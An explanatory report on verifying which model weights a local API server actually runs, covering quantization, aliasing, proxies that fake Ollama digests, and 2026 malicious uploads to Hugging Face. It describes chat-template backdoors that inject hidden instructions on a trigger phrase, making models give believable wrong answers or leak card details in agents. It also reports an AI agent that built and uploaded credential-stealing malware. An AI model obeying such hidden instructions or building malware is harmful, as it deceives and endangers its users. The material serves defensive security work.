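# Provenance and verification of model weights served through local API servers

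## What runs behind a local model endpoint?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people use one over the internet, on machines run by the company that sells access, but users can also download a model and run it at home or in the office. To do this, they start a model server, a program that loads the model and answers requests over a network interface. The server receives requests at an address called its endpoint. Software that sends requests there, such as a chat window, a code editor or an automated agent, is a client, and whoever controls the machine running the server is the operator.

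A client sends the endpoint a model name and some text, and receives text back but never the model itself. Someone has usually converted, compressed, re-uploaded and renamed the model since the company trained it, and each of these steps can make the served model differ from the one the client named.

### From the publisher's weights to a single file

Qwen3.5-4B, for example, is a small model from Qwen, the model-building team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen trained the model, producing about four billion numbers called weights, which determine what the model computes. Qwen is the model's publisher, meaning the party that first released those weights.

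A usable model consists of weights, a tokenizer, a chat template and configuration settings such as the number of layers, which together are called the model artifact. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece, or token, with a whole number, because the model computes only on numbers. The chat template turns a conversation into one continuous text in the format the model was trained on, for instance by marking where the user's turn begins and where the model's reply should start. Most templates are programs in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops, and the server runs the template on every request, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. Anyone who can edit the template can therefore add instructions that the user never sees.

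Publishers upload their artifacts to a hub, a public site for downloading models. The largest hub is Hugging Face, where weights are usually stored in the safetensors format, which holds tensors (arrays of weights) and no executable code. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) notes that a format that can run arbitrary code on loading is a security risk, and safetensors excludes code for this reason. The tokenizer, template and configuration are stored in separate files alongside the weights.

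Many local programs read a different format, GGUF. The GGML software project designed it with single-file deployment as the first aim, so a conversion script combines the safetensors weights and their companion files into one GGUF file. Fogel and colleagues describe three parts, in order: a short header that starts with the letters "GGUF" and gives the number of tensors and settings; the settings themselves, including the tokenizer and chat template; and the weights.

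The converted file is still large. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, four billion weights fill about 8 gigabytes. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish sixteen codes, say the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The quantizing program takes a small block of weights, picks a scale for the block, divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest code. The file keeps the codes and the scale, and the server multiplies them to get approximate weights back. With four weights and a scale of 0.05:

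| Original weight | Weight ÷ 0.05 | Stored code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.20 |
| −0.34 | −6.8 | −7 | −0.35 |
| 0.08 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

The four codes take 16 bits where the weights took 64, and the whole block shares the extra bits needed to store the scale. Decoding recovers none of the four weights exactly. Other scales are possible. At 0.045 the same weights become 5, −8, 2 and 0, and the largest error is still 0.02. In the GGUF formats that most people use, the program searches for the scale that gives each block the smallest error, as Liu and Tsai (2026) describe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Many people who quantize models also supply an importance matrix, which contains statistics from running the model over sample text, so that errors in the more influential weights count for more. Two people who start from the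 same weights and work honestly can therefore end up with different files, so nobody can check a quantized copy simply by comparing its bytes with the publisher's.

*GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists Unsloth's 8-bit file of Qwen3.5-4B at 4.48 gigabytes and its 4-bit file at 2.74 gigabytes. Unsloth is an account that publishes ready-to-run copies of other people's models. The 4-bit file is labeled Q4_K_M, a mixture in which most tensors get about four bits per weight and some get more. This is one reason the file is more than half the size of the 8-bit one.

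### Why the copy usually comes from a third party

Publishers typically release full-precision weights and leave quantization to others, according to Fogel and colleagues. The quantizer, who makes and distributes the quantized copy, is often an individual enthusiast or a small company with no formal tie to the publisher. Users could quantize a model themselves, but they would have to download the full weights, install the conversion tools and, for the best results, compute an importance matrix. The quantizer has already done this work and usually offers several versions. Liu and Tsai found 23 different quantizations of the smallest Qwen3.5 model in one repository by bartowski, a prolific quantizer. The user picks one that fits in memory. Ollama (2026), the maker of a popular model server, advises having 8 gigabytes free for a model of seven billion weights and 32 gigabytes for one of 33 billion.

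The result is a very large body of second-hand files. Fogel and colleagues found that in April 2026 Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, and that GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantized distributions on the site. Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, put the total at 176,000 public GGUF models in a May 2026 post, *Local AI is having its moment!* Delangue added that about 9,200 new ones appeared each month in March and April, up from an earlier average of about 5,100.

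Very few of these files come from the models' publishers. Qwen made only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models, fewer than two in a thousand, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year study. People also derive further models from copies. Hugging Face ranks Unsloth third, after Qwen and Google, among the sources of derived models, in a passage of the study quoted by Constellation Research. Researchers use third-party conversions too. Six of the seven GGUF repositories used in the experiments in *PRISM* (2026), a paper on how quantization changes a model, belong to third-party quantizers.

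All of these are counts of files and repositories. The number of people who run local models is much harder to determine, because a downloaded model works without contacting the hub again.

### From the hub to an answer

Much of this runs on llama.cpp, a C++ program by Georgi Gerganov. When it appeared in March 2023, its stated goal was to run a model at 4 bits on a MacBook, as Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*. The team behind it joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the main model hub and the main local engine are now developed at the same company. llama.cpp loads a GGUF file, runs the model on an ordinary processor or a graphics card, and includes its own server. One command can fetch a model from Hugging Face and start serving it.

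Ollama and LM Studio make that engine easier to use. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined the August 2025 versions of both and found llama.cpp inside each. Ollama is a background server with a command line and a library of ready-made models that the user downloads by name. LM Studio is a desktop application for finding, downloading and chatting with models, and it can also open an endpoint for other software.

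vLLM comes from a different setting. Its developers built it for graphics-card servers that answer many users at once, and it normally loads a publisher's safetensors files directly, with no GGUF step. For a single user the difference in speed has narrowed: Classmethod (2026) measured Ollama's 0.32 releases as level with vLLM at producing one stream of text.

All four programs accept requests in the format that OpenAI established for its own online service, so a client written for one can usually work with another once the server address is changed. *Start the LLM server with llama.cpp*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, starts a server with a 4-bit copy of the large model DeepSeek-R1 and notes that clients can reach such a server over the network from another computer. "Local" here means that the user or the user's organisation controls the machine, wherever it is.

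To serve the 2.74-gigabyte Qwen file with Ollama, the operator writes a text file whose main line is the word FROM followed by the path to the GGUF file, then runs a command that registers the model under a name the operator chooses. A second command copies any registered model to a new name; Ollama's own example copies "llama3.2" to "my-model". The server then listens on port 11434, and a client sends it a short message with two main fields, the model's name and the prompt.

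The server processes the request out of the client's sight. It uses the model name only to find an entry in the operator's own list, then loads the file registered there and applies the chat template to the conversation. The tokenizer converts the result into numbers. The engine uses these numbers and the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. The server then sends back the text.

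### Five claims about one file

Model files are often identified by a cryptographic hash, a function that reduces data of any length to a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, the common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing any byte of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digest. Comparing digests is therefore enough to tell whether two files match, however large they are.

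The signer computes a digital signature from a file's digest and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the file and the key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. The verifier has to learn whose key it is in some other way, because the signature doesn't identify the key's owner.

People who call a model "verified" may mean any of several things:

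1. The file is unaltered: its bytes are the ones that somebody recorded earlier.
2. A named party published it.
3. Its maker produced it from the stated inputs, for example from Qwen's weights with a particular quantization recipe.
4. It is the file now running behind the endpoint.
5. It behaves as expected.

A matching digest shows that a downloaded file is the one its uploader listed, but not that the uploader is trustworthy. Suppose a company wants to run Qwen3.5-4B on some old laptops and chooses a 2-bit copy to save memory. An employee downloads one and finds that its SHA-256 digest matches the digest on the download page. But anyone can open an account under a name that resembles a well-known quantizer's and upload a doctored model with its correct digest.

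The employee therefore looks for a signed copy and checks the signature against a key that actually belongs to the well-known quantizer. The company then knows who published the file, but not what went into it. As Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a model with a hidden backdoor. An honest one can also start from the wrong weights by mistake. Quantizers do make statements about their inputs. Atomic Chat, for example, says on the page for its *Qwen3.5 4B GGUF* that it built the files directly from Qwen's original weights and did not repack someone else's. A signature on that page would prove that Atomic Chat made the statement, but not that the statement is true.

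Suppose an independent party repeats the quantization from Qwen's weights and gets the same bytes, which establishes where the file came from. The endpoint could still be serving a different model because an administrator registered one under the same name for a test a week earlier and forgot to undo it. Every check on the file would still pass, since the copy on the company's server has not changed.

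The administrator corrects the entry and the server loads the right file, but the answers are useless because rounding to 2 bits has destroyed too much of the model. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of what small models lose under heavy quantization, reports 2-bit builds that are unusable yet ship without any warning. In one, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to about 2,400 times its baseline. A single perplexity measurement or a quiz on a hundred common words is enough to catch a failure that large, and the study recommends running one of them before deployment. Milder damage is harder to spot, since small models below 4 bits can still write fluently after losing the meanings of rarer words.

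## What can a client learn about the model through the API?

The administrator in the last example left a test model registered under the name the company uses every day. Querying the server is the quickest way to find a mistake like that, and can expose it within seconds. Every response includes a model name, and most model servers can also list the installed models with their sizes, formats and sometimes digests. This information can't expose a dishonest operator, though, because the operator's own software supplies all of it.

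### One request and its response

A chat request in OpenAI's format is a piece of JSON, a plain-text notation made of named fields. The `model` field holds a name and the `messages` field holds the conversation so far. Clients often add settings such as `temperature`, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and `max_tokens`, which limits the length of the reply. The server sends back another piece of JSON with these main fields:

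| Field | Contents | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | a label for this response | the server program |
| `created` | the time of the response | the server's clock |
| `model` | a model name | the request or the operator's settings |
| `choices` | the reply and the reason it ended | the model's output, as the server passes it on |
| `usage` | the number of tokens read and written | the server's count |
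| `system_fingerprint` | a short code | the server program |

Two of these, `model` and `system_fingerprint`, appear to identify the model. OpenAI added the fingerprint so that customers could notice backend changes to its service, but in llama.cpp and Ollama it stays the same when the operator loads a different model. llama.cpp fills the field with its build tag, for example "b8681-Debian", according to *A tour of llama.cpp's llama-server HTTP endpoints*. Ollama always sends "fp_ollama".

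The token counts are a little more informative. Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, so they split the same prompt into a different number of tokens. A client that has the expected model's tokenizer and chat template can count the tokens itself and compare. A mismatch means something is wrong, but a match rules out very little, because a 2-bit or backdoored copy normally keeps the original's tokenizer.

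Ollama's native format adds timings. In one of its examples, the server generated 18 tokens in 52 milliseconds, or about 343 tokens per second. A client can check the reported speed against its own clock, but speed doesn't reliably identify the model, because a small model on a modest machine may run as fast as a larger one on a good graphics card.

vLLM offers some extras that a client can switch on in the request. One of the options in vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* returns the full prompt as it stood after the chat template had run. This helps a client that trusts the operator but not whoever made the template, since any instructions the template added will be there to read. Another option returns a "weight version" for each stretch of the reply, which is useful where somebody updates the weights while the server is running. The weight version is a label, though, and not a digest of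 the weights.

### The name is the operator's choice

Some programs can request only the model name built into them. For these, Ollama recommends copying a local model to that name, for example with `ollama cp llama3.2 gpt-3.5-turbo`. Requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has never released for download, then go to a small Llama model on the user's own machine. The responses also carry the new name, so a colleague who later connects another program to the same server sees only "gpt-3.5-turbo". Ollama gives the same advice for programs written for Anthropic's service, with qwen3-coder copied to claude-3-5-sonnet.

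In vLLM the operator sets the model's name when starting the server. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the manual for a supported version of vLLM that the company sells, describes an option called `--served-model-name`, which accepts one or more names. The server accepts requests for any of them and puts the first in every response. If an operator loaded a model with 0.6 billion weights and listed the names "Qwen3.5-4B" and "assistant", every client would receive answers labeled "Qwen3.5-4B". If the operator leaves the option out, the name is the model's Hugging Face repository or its path on disk, and a folder on disk can have any name regardless of the weights it holds. The server also puts the chosen name in its performance metrics, so a monitoring dashboard built on those metrics can't be used to check the label.

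llama.cpp has an `--alias` option. A developer's log in llama.cpp's *server : ignore --alias when using --models-preset*, a 2026 change to the program, shows how loosely an alias is tied to a model. The developer had started a server that manages several models and supplied the alias "Gemma 4 E4B UD Q8_K_XL". The server tried to attach the alias to a tiny test model called stories260K, and stopped only because another entry already had that name. The change makes the server ignore the alias in this situation. LM Studio's command-line tool likewise lets the operator give a model an identifier of their own when loading it, and clients then request the model by that identifier.

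The renaming can also happen before the request reaches a model server. Many organisations use a gateway, a program that passes each request to one of several servers. *Model Alias*, from the manual of the gateway LiteLLM, gives the example of displaying "GPT-3.5" to the user while calling a different version of that model. Another gateway, Olla, can map one name onto different models on different kinds of server. The example in Olla's *model aliases* is a home network with Ollama on a workstation, LM Studio on a MacBook and llama.cpp on a third machine, all reachable under the name "llama3". Two identical requests may therefore reach different model files.

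Even an accurate model name doesn't fully identify the weights and settings in use. vLLM loads the default version of a repository unless the operator specifies a revision, so the weights served under a name can change when the publisher updates them. The operator can also have vLLM quantize the weights or apply a different chat template without changing the name.

### What the metadata calls return

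Ollama lists its models at the path `/api/tags`. According to Ollama's *List models*, the server returns each model's name, size in bytes, date of last change, a SHA-256 digest of its contents, and details such as its file format, family, number of weights and quantization type. The sample entry is for gemma3, a 3.34-gigabyte GGUF model with 4.3 billion weights, quantized to Q4_K_M.

Because the digest depends on the contents and not on the name, it exposes aliases. After the copying command above, the list would show llama3.2 and gpt-3.5-turbo with the same digest, and the details would show llama as the family for both. The company with the forgotten test model could have caught its mistake by recording the digest when it approved the Qwen file and comparing it with the one in the list. A client program can make that comparison every time it starts, with almost no overhead.

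The list from `/api/tags` also identifies models that run remotely, with one field for the remote model's name and another for its host's address. Ollama runs some models, such as gpt-oss:120b-cloud, on its own computers. The user still sends requests to an address on their own machine, and the local server forwards them to ollama.com.

A second call, `/api/show`, returns more about a single model, including its chat template, license, default settings and the file from which the operator registered it. The list in OpenAI's format, at `/v1/models`, gives much less detail. Ollama fills its `owned_by` field with the Ollama username under which the model appears, or with "library" if there is none, so the field does not necessarily name the publisher. The copied Llama model would be listed as owned by "library" rather than by Meta or OpenAI.

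Other programs that implement `/api/tags` fill in the fields differently. Pico AI Homelab, a model server with an Ollama-compatible interface, takes the digest from Hugging Face and always gives the size as 1000, according to its *Models API*. This digest identifies the entry on Hugging Face, so it presumably stays the same if the copy on disk is damaged or altered. A client that relies on a digest therefore has to know which program sent it and how that program obtains it.

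### Servers that imitate Ollama

JetBrains' code editors have an AI assistant that can connect to Ollama. To use that connection with models that run only on other companies' computers, some developers wrote programs that accept requests in Ollama's format and forward them. The entry *ollama api proxy* in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of open-source software describes one that forwards requests to OpenAI, Google or OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. The proxy listens on Ollama's usual port and requires no login from the client. The operator writes a list that can give any hosted model any name.

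The proxy has no model files, but it fills in the digest field in Ollama's format. The documentation page *GET /api/tags* describes the value as a SHA-256 digest of the model's name, but the code on the same page only removes everything except letters and digits from the name and puts "sha256:" in front. The model gpt-4o-mini therefore gets the digest "sha256:gpt4omini", as the sample output in Ollama API Proxy's *custom models* confirms. The proxy always reports the size as one billion bytes and the date of the last change as the time of the request.

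The author doesn't seem to have intended to deceive anyone. The values keep client programs from failing on a missing field, and anyone who opens the proxy's front page can read that Ollama is running "in proxy mode". A careful client would notice the fake digest, because a real one has 64 hexadecimal characters and this one has nine characters, some of them not hexadecimal. But an operator who wanted to pass the check would need to change only one line of the code to return a real model's digest, copied from a public page. The client would then receive the same value as from a genuine Ollama server with the right file.

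A different program with a similar name, Ollama Proxy, imitates Ollama more closely. Its front page returns "Ollama is running". The sample model list in its *API Reference* includes Google's Gemini Pro, whose weights Google has not released, as a GGUF file with 7 billion weights. The listed digest has 16 characters and looks like a placeholder. Other signs of the proxy are a version number ending in "openrouter", mostly empty fields from `/api/show`, and timings of zero in the sample responses, but ordinary use doesn't reveal them. Ollama Proxy's *Usage Examples* shows Ollama's own command-line program and Python library working with the proxy unmodified.

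Ollama Proxy's *Multi-Provider Support* describes settings with which the proxy can switch to the next available provider when the first one fails, so the company that computes the answer may change between requests. A user who chose a local model for privacy would be sending every prompt to one of these companies. Ecosyste.ms' *ProxyAsLocalModel* (2025) lists a program that presents remote models as either Ollama or LM Studio, again for the JetBrains assistant.

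### Why a self-report cannot verify the reporter

If the server returns the digest that the client knows belongs to the approved file, this is strong evidence against an accidental mix-up but not against deliberate substitution. If the operator had loaded the wrong file by mistake and the software were genuine, a matching digest would be practically impossible. But an operator who loads a different model on purpose can look up the approved digest as easily as the client can and alter the reply to match. The client would therefore expect the same digest whether the server has the right file or the operator has deliberately replaced it, so the digest doesn't favor either explanation over the other.

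Some made-up numbers show the effect. Say the client begins by thinking that the file is right with a probability of 90%, wrong by mistake with 8%, and wrong through deception with 2%. The correct digest eliminates the 8%. By Bayes' rule the probability that the file is right becomes

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02) ≈ 0.978.

One short request has reduced the total risk from 10% to about 2.2%. However, all of the remaining risk is deception, and its probability has risen slightly, from 2% to 2.2%. Repeating the request or also querying `/api/show` and `/v1/models` does not lower this risk, because a deceptive operator controls those replies too.

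A client can't confirm which model answers its prompts even by sending a fresh random number and requiring a digest of that number and the whole model file together. A correct digest proves that the operator has the file, because computing it takes the complete file and the operator can't copy the result from a public page. But the operator can keep the approved file on disk to compute these digests and use another model to answer the prompts.

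Asking the model for its name does not help identify it. The answer can only come from the model's training or instructions, and the operator can put any name into the instructions through the chat template.

The client therefore needs evidence that the operator can't simply write, and there are three places to get it:

1. Somebody the client trusts can inspect the host machine, find the running program and compute the digest of the file it has loaded.
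2. The processor can sign a statement about the software it started, using a key that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. This is hardware attestation.
3. The answers themselves can carry evidence, either because the client compares them with those of a trusted copy of the model or because the server attaches a mathematical proof of the computation.

### When client and operator are the same person

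The argument above matters little in practice for someone who runs Ollama on a laptop for their own use. The operator and the client are the same person, who has no reason to deceive themselves and can compute the digest directly from the files in the model folder. The remaining risks are mistakes, which `/api/tags` detects well, and interference by someone else. Interference is a real possibility because Ollama requires no login for requests from the same machine, so other programs there can send the same model-management commands as the owner.

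When someone else runs the server, a client can trust its report about the model only as far as the client trusts the operator. An employee can reasonably accept the model list from a server run by the company's own IT department, which is more likely to make a mistake than to lie. A customer who pays for a large model has less reason to trust the list, because the seller saves money by running a smaller model.

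An API key doesn't help a client verify the server or the model. It is a secret that the client includes in each request so that the server can decide whether to answer, and a client that sends it to an impostor reveals it. Ollama's server ignores the key, according to a comment in Ollama's examples, which supply the word "ollama" because OpenAI's client library requires a key. vLLM checks keys if the operator sets one, but only for some addresses. The vLLM project warns that `/invocations`, which gives access to the same model, stays open.

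When a client opens an encrypted (https) connection, the server presents a certificate that links a name such as ai.example.com to a cryptographic key, and shows that it holds the matching private key. If the client trusts the certificate's issuer, it can verify that it has reached the holder of that name, and nobody along the way can read or change the text. Over a plain http connection to another machine, a stranger on the network could swap the answers in transit. The certificate doesn't show what the holder of the name does with the request. In vLLM, the operator sets the certificate, the key and the model's name through startup options, according to Red Hat's documentation.

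The encryption may also end before the request reaches the model. vLLM recommends placing the server behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and forwards them. The certificate usually belongs to that proxy, so the client has verified the proxy's identity rather than that of the server running the model.

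## How have model files been altered before people download them?

An honest operator can still serve a bad model if somebody altered the files before the operator downloaded them. Security researchers found several cases of this on public hubs in 2026. The attackers put Python code next to the model, appended a program to a file, or rewrote the chat template. In most cases, they left the weights unchanged or supplied none.

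These attackers uploaded the files from their own accounts, usually under familiar model names. In July 2026, AI agents also broke into Hugging Face, which raised the question of whether an intruder could alter a genuine publisher's files stored there.

### Models that run code when they load

Some model formats let a file run code when it is loaded, although loading should only copy numbers into memory. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to train models, traditionally saves weights with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction makes Python call a function chosen by whoever wrote the file. That function normally assembles an array of weights, but in a malicious file it can run any command on the machine during loading, before anyone has sent the model a prompt.

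The safetensors format doesn't store executable code, but a repository with safetensors weights can still hold Python files. Some new models have a structure that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, doesn't support yet, so their publishers include the code that defines it. The library finds this code through the model's configuration file and runs it if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The code can then do anything the user's account can do.

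On 24 November 2026 the software security company JFrog reported a repository that carried malicious code in both Python files and pickle files. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account had published what it called a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. Instead of a model, the Python files and two pickle files each contained code to steal passwords and access keys from the server that loaded them. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block such pickles by default, but the Python files can still run if someone has switched on `trust_remote_code`.

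JFrog traced the repository to an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but did not identify the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, which published the agent's keys. Five hours later, the account was renamed and used to upload a second fake model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in the campaign the same day, and JFrog knows of no victims.

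In October 2026, the firm Pluto Security reported a campaign that Antipov (2026) describes in a Russian-language account, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. It involved 31 repositories from seven accounts, which posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on graphics-card servers. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

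The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto warns against counting downloads as infections, since the code ran only for users who had allowed it. Other evidence does point to real victims. The firm estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, and it saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time. They stopped about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator stepped in.

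Both attacks depended on `trust_remote_code` being switched on. Genuine copies of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 load with it off, because Transformers already includes the code for both. Checking the file list would also have shown that some of the repositories had no weights. Operators who serve only GGUF files with llama.cpp aren't exposed to this kind of attack, because llama.cpp has its own code for each model type it supports and doesn't run Python files from the repository.

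### A program behind the weights

In 2024 Patrick Peng reported that a chat template in a GGUF file could run commands on a machine that loaded the file with llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper for llama.cpp. Fogel and colleagues note that the wrapper's developers fixed this by restricting what templates can do. The GGUF attacks that became public in November 2026 did not rely on such a flaw.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan, for the security project Malspark, found five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts, with a total of 2,428 downloads by the next day. Düzgün calls these downloads victims in the title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads and not people; the number of machines the attackers reached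 is unknown.

Two of the repositories came from an account called Mir2k. Their files had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights, but the models still loaded and ran normally. A GGUF file begins with a header and tables that give the position and size of every tensor. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio ignore anything after the last tensor, so an attachment there doesn't change the model's answers or trigger a warning. The safetensors loader rejects a file unless the tensors listed in the header exactly fill the rest of the file, so a file with a program appended won't load.

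Anyone can do the same arithmetic for a GGUF file. If the weights start at byte 12,000,000 and the last tensor ends 2,728,000,000 bytes later, the file should be about 2.740 gigabytes long, apart from a little padding. If it is 2.751 gigabytes long, about 11 million bytes serve no purpose in the model. Malspark's free scanner, gguf-radar, looks for such extra bytes and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. The arithmetic alone can't rule out all hidden data, because Düzgün hid data in two other places in laboratory tests.

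The attached program can't start by itself. Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contain an instruction to begin every reply with a command that starts the hidden program if the user runs it. People who downloaded the files before the change therefore have the program but not the template that prompts them to run it.

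A company that had recorded a file's digest on 24 November would have noticed the new template two days later, because the template is part of the GGUF file. But the digest would not have revealed the attached program, which was there from the beginning, so somebody has to examine the first version too.

The other account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. When the user's message contains a common phrase, their template adds a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

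By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but one of the files was still available from Ollama's library. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, identified it without downloading the model by requesting only its manifest, which lists the model's files and their digests. The model file's SHA-256 digest matched that of the malicious file in Malspark's report. Ollama's page showed 173 downloads. An organisation can also search its own servers for known malicious files by digest, whatever their names.

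### Chat templates in the laboratory

Fogel and colleagues measured how well attacks of this kind work before Malspark reported real ones. They altered the templates of 18 models from seven families, ranging from one billion to 72 billion weights, without changing the weights. An altered template produces exactly the same text as the original unless the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, in which case it inserts an instruction at the start of the model's input.

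In the first experiment, this instruction told the model to give wrong but believable answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the phrase. With the original template and no phrase, the models got 89.6% right on average. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed this average by less than two percentage points. Together they lowered it to 14.8%.

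| Model family | Correct, original template and no phrase | Correct, altered template and phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |

The wrong answers were hard to spot for anyone who didn't already know the right ones. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model correctly answered the priesthood under normal conditions but said medicine when the altered template was active.

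The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. On average, success rates stayed within about 5% of those on llama.cpp. This is expected because each engine ran the bundled template before passing any text to the model. Changing engines is therefore no defense, but an operator can start llama.cpp with a separate, reviewed template file, which the server will use instead of the bundled one.

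An altered template can do more harm in an agent than producing a wrong answer. In one demonstration, researchers altered the template of a model used by an agent to shop on a mock website. In all four trials in which the template became active, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing to the server in three trials where the template stayed inactive. This was a very small test, but larger ones gave similar results for some models. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of runs with an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B. It succeeded in only 19% with Qwen3-8B, which often ran out of tokens while still reasoning or focused on the user's task.

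These figures apply only once the phrase has appeared. The researchers added it themselves in the accuracy tests and on AgentDojo, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would type it. Trying a model out is a poor check because, until someone uses the phrase, the model receives the same text as it would from a clean template, and its answers show no sign of the change. vLLM's option to return the full prompt would reveal the extra instruction, but only on a request that contained the phrase.

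Reading the template works better. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting it from the GGUF file and comparing it line by line with the one in the publisher's repository. Their own changes added fewer than ten lines, which a person skimming a template of several hundred lines could easily miss but a comparison shows immediately. However, many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions, and the comparison flags those changes too, so somebody has to judge each one.

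A hub could have people read every template once and then review only new ones. This may be less work than it sounds, because Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in all the GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026.

### Look-alike and abandoned names

A Hugging Face address consists of an account name, a slash and a model name. An uploader can reuse a famous model's name, so only the account name shows who uploaded the files. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copied its description almost word for word and included a script that installed a password-stealing program on Windows machines.

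The fake repository looked more convincing because it appeared popular. It reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Both numbers were probably inflated. An attacker who can automate downloads can make any repository look widely used, so people who choose the copy with the most downloads may be relying on a number the uploader faked.

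Other attackers create repositories named after models before those models are released. Besides its two malicious models, Mir2k had created twelve empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. Anyone searching for one of these models on its release day might have found Mir2k's repository among the first results. Cornelißen advises people to follow the link from the publisher's website instead of searching for the model by name.

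Even a correct address can become unsafe if someone else takes control of it. If a company deletes its account and the hub lets somebody else register the name, old tutorials and installation scripts will still contain the address, and anyone who follows them will download whatever the new owner has put there. A script that also checks the file's digest would stop with an error, because the new owner's file would not match the old one.

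### What hub scanners catch

Hugging Face scans every upload. According to Fogel and colleagues, the scans include a search for known malware, a check for dangerous pickle files, and analyses with tools from Protect AI and JFrog. These scans look for programs and file structures that have caused harm before. They are much less suited to judging what a new Python script does or how a sentence in a template would affect a model's behavior.

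The scanners missed much of what this section has described. According to Antipov, they found no threat in the most popular of the fake Qwen2 repositories. They also gave no warning about the second model in the JFrog case, which had Python code but no pickle files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners did not react to Malspark's five models while they were online. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered templates to Hugging Face and published a screenshot of one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, that had passed the completed scan without a flag. They informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had promised a fix when the paper appeared.

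Cornelißen notes, citing Hugging Face's documentation, that the company's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. Even the 4-bit copy of the small Qwen3.5-4B model is larger than that.

These cases make the scanners look worse than they are, because researchers write about attacks that got through and rarely about uploads that the scanners flagged within minutes. A clean result is still reasonable evidence that a file contains no known virus or ordinary malicious pickle, but it is very weak evidence that the chat template is safe.

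### How common are altered files?

Five malicious repositories in 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000, but most of those repositories contain no GGUF files, so this figure understates how common the problem is among GGUF models. If the site's count of GGUF repositories kept growing at its spring rate, it would have risen from about 180,000 in April to around 240,000 by late November, and about one in 48,000 would have been malicious.

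Both figures count only what one scan could find on one day. The scan read 572,184 chat templates and looked for hidden data in GGUF files. Its count of five excludes repositories whose malicious code is in Python files, such as the fake Qwen2 models, and any that Hugging Face had already removed. Mir2k activated its templates on the day of the scan, so a search of templates alone one day earlier would have found three malicious models. Inspecting templates and leftover bytes also doesn't detect altered weights, whether whoever quantized the model changed them on purpose or the publisher's weights become harmful only after quantization.

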